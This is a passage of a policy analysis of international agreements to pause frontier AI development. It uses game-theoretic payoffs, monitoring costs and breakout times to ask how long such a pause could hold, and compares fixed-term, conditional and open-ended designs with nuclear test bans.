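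Whether the pause survives depends on what it is worth to each side. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5, in arbitrary units, if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheater in time, both go back to racing and get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

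A shorter window means monitors must work faster to reach that 32 per cent, and faster monitoring costs more. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing.

| Month of the pause | Chips compared with the start | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Price of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2× | 10.25 | 1.01 |
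| 12 | 4× | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 8× | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 16× | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The price of monitoring reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed to ensure they comply.

Two changes make the pause last longer in the model. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the pause can hold until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

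In this model, a country complies because cheating does not raise its average payoff, but this gives the other country limited protection. At the 32 per cent threshold, a secret programme has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. At the start of the pause, the most that either country would spend on monitoring provides only a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that insisted on 90 per cent would need monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times the value of cooperation. Governments that care more about security than average payoffs might therefore refuse this agreement at the outset.

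### What the dates depend on

Gan is open about how much of this is assumed. No evidence guides the values that the two countries place on survival and control, and the price of monitoring is illustrative too. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing one input at a time moves the last month in which the pause can hold:

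| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in an open race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
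| The follower has as many chips as the leader and relies on its own research | Never holds |
| Full-speed development would take 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The results are even more sensitive to how dangerous governments think the race is, and greater fear of AI does not always make the pause last longer. The payoffs above assume milder risks than the rest of the model, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. If governments believed that figure, the pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Early in the pause, the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. If governments thought an open race had only a 28 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation would be worth less and the pause would fail at month 0.1.

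Gan's window is probably too short because it counts the follower's breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI model. In Gan's model, even a follower that cheats for all 36 months loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as carry out a crippling cyberattack.

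Gan also assumes that the pause stops all research on capabilities, which makes the window too long, at least for the limits that governments are most likely to adopt. Under a compute cap, algorithms would keep improving while chips accumulated, so a secret programme would speed up more than it does in the model.

The dates are therefore not forecasts. More robust than any of them is the reason the window shrinks, which is that computing power grows while AI models do not improve. If an agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months for as long as the freeze lasted. Freezing chips would be a much greater sacrifice than halting training, because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

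Nuclear testing did not have this problem. A state's ability to benefit from a test does not double every year during a halt, and scientists with experience of testing retire. The testing halt could therefore continue for decades without a plan for ending it, but an AI halt probably needs one from the start.

### Choosing the length in advance

One way to plan a halt is to start from how much time governments would need to react if someone broke it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it tried to build one. For AI, governments could estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and set the limit so that this leaves them enough time to respond.

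That time is hard to estimate, because each better model speeds up work on the next. A sensible target might be two or three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. The limit would also have to tighten when someone published a better algorithm or released a powerful model openly.

This approach directly addresses the problem Gan identifies, but it could demand a great deal. If developers are within a year or two of a model that can improve itself without human help, freezing today's frontier would not leave enough time. Developers would have to delete their best models, or governments would have to cut the number of chips anyone may use. Deletion would gain only about six to eight months, because the best open models trail the frontier by that much and nobody can recall them. Few governments would accept an authority that could order a leading company to destroy its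 main product.

The AI Futures Project sets dates instead. Under its Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

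Five years is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough, because the pause under Plan A would begin at a much higher level of capability and after six years in which the two countries could build up their monitoring. Monitoring might also be cheaper by then. But the plan would need a way to keep the response window open, most obviously by controlling chips.

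*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, combines a fixed term with conditions. The agreement would create an organisation on its first day and give it a set period to work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. The members would then raise the compute limit in steps as those conditions were met. Finke wants conditions that track the real risk, that everyone can check, that leave governments enough control and that resemble something states have accepted before. These aims conflict. A date is easy to check but is unrelated to safety, while a council of safety experts might judge the risk well but would take the decision away from governments.

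Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. The CTBT would require six months if it were in force. The National Research Council judged that six months' notice would hardly delay a test, because preparing one takes longer anyway. A notice period would matter more for AI, since a company with idle chips could otherwise start training the same day.

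Four months' notice of withdrawal would give the other side adequate warning early in a halt but too little later on. In Gan's main example, the follower would still need 8.61 months to catch up after a year of the halt, but only about four after 32 months. A party that withdrew at that point could also legally prepare its data and chips during the notice period. The notice period would have to get longer as the halt went on, or inspections would have to continue until it ended.

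| Proposal | What sets the length | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, as in the Iran deal | The time needed to get from permitted to dangerous models | Estimating it, and possibly deleting models |
| Plan A | Fixed dates, 2035 to 2040 | Keeping the response window open for five years |
| Finke's agreement | A fixed term, then agreed conditions | Agreeing on what counts as safe |

### Whether progress would jump when the halt ends

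Critics of pauses argue that a halt only postpones progress, because developers keep buying chips and use all of them at once when the halt ends. Nuclear testing offers some support for this, since the Soviet Union and the United States tested at a very high rate after the halt of 1958–61.

Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of the jump. Without a pause, the leader takes 18 months to get from the starting point to AI that surpasses human scientists. After a pause, it covers the same ground with more chips:

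| Length of the pause (months) | Time needed after the restart (months) | Net delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

On these assumptions, the objection is about half right. A two-year pause delays the end point by about one year, and the final stretch takes a third of the time it would have taken without the pause.

A shorter final stretch would be worth accepting if researchers used the pause well. In the model, both countries continue their safety research, and a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. But that result assumes all danger ends when the first country reaches the goal. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it reaches the goal too, the same pause cuts the chance from 99 to 79 per cent.

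Gan's model captures only part of the worry about a jump. In it, faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which makes each later step more dangerous, but it also means fewer months of exposure to each AI model. The model assumes that the danger of a step does not otherwise depend on how soon it follows the last one. People who worry about a jump think it does, because developers would have less time to notice problems with one AI model before they trained the next. Gan's figures cannot show whether they are right.

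Governments could prevent most of the jump by lifting the limit gradually, as Finke proposes. If developers' computing power doubled every six months, they would have 16 times as much after a two-year halt as when it began. If the limit then doubled every six months, the largest training runs would stay two years behind where they would have been without the halt. Inspectors would have to stay after the halt ended, for as long as the limit kept rising. Developers might also buy fewer chips if they knew they could not use them all for training, though most would still want chips to serve their customers.

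### An open-ended halt or one with conditions

The CTBT has no end date, and the halt on testing has no agreed conditions for ending. An open-ended halt suits nuclear testing because the main powers lose little by waiting. An AI halt would postpone benefits as well as dangers, and governments and companies would disagree more each year about whether to keep it in place. An open-ended AI halt would therefore be more likely to end because somebody broke it than because everyone agreed that it had achieved its purpose.

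A fixed term makes cheating less attractive near the end of a pause, because everyone will soon be free to restart. In Gan's main example, the pause is at risk of breaking down from month 18.9, when a secret programme needs 6.89 months to catch up. If the pause were due to end before month 25 or so, a programme started then could not overtake the leader before the restart. A two-year pause might therefore last its full term under conditions in which a three-year one would break down. This is only a rough guide, because a cheater could still narrow the gap, which Gan's payoffs do not measure.

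The drawback of a known end date, Finke notes, is that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race and can time their lobbying to the renewal decision. Policymakers also have little experience to draw on when writing conditions for ending a limit. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty.

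States have more experience with renewing short commitments. The lasting halt on testing began as short commitments, one year from Gorbachev and nine months from the US Congress, and became open-ended only after governments had found it acceptable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members made it permanent. For AI, a renewable term of one to two years seems better than an open-ended halt or Plan A's five years. It would be short enough to keep the response window reasonably wide, and each renewal would let governments adjust the limit, the inspections and the number of chips.

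The effect of a renewable limit would depend heavily on what happens if the parties cannot agree at renewal. If the limit lapses, a government that wants to race only has to wait. If it continues unchanged, a government can block any relaxation in order to hold back a rival, and the rival may leave the agreement. A limit that rises slowly unless the parties agree otherwise would avoid both outcomes, but it would let training runs grow even if no one had shown that larger ones were safe.
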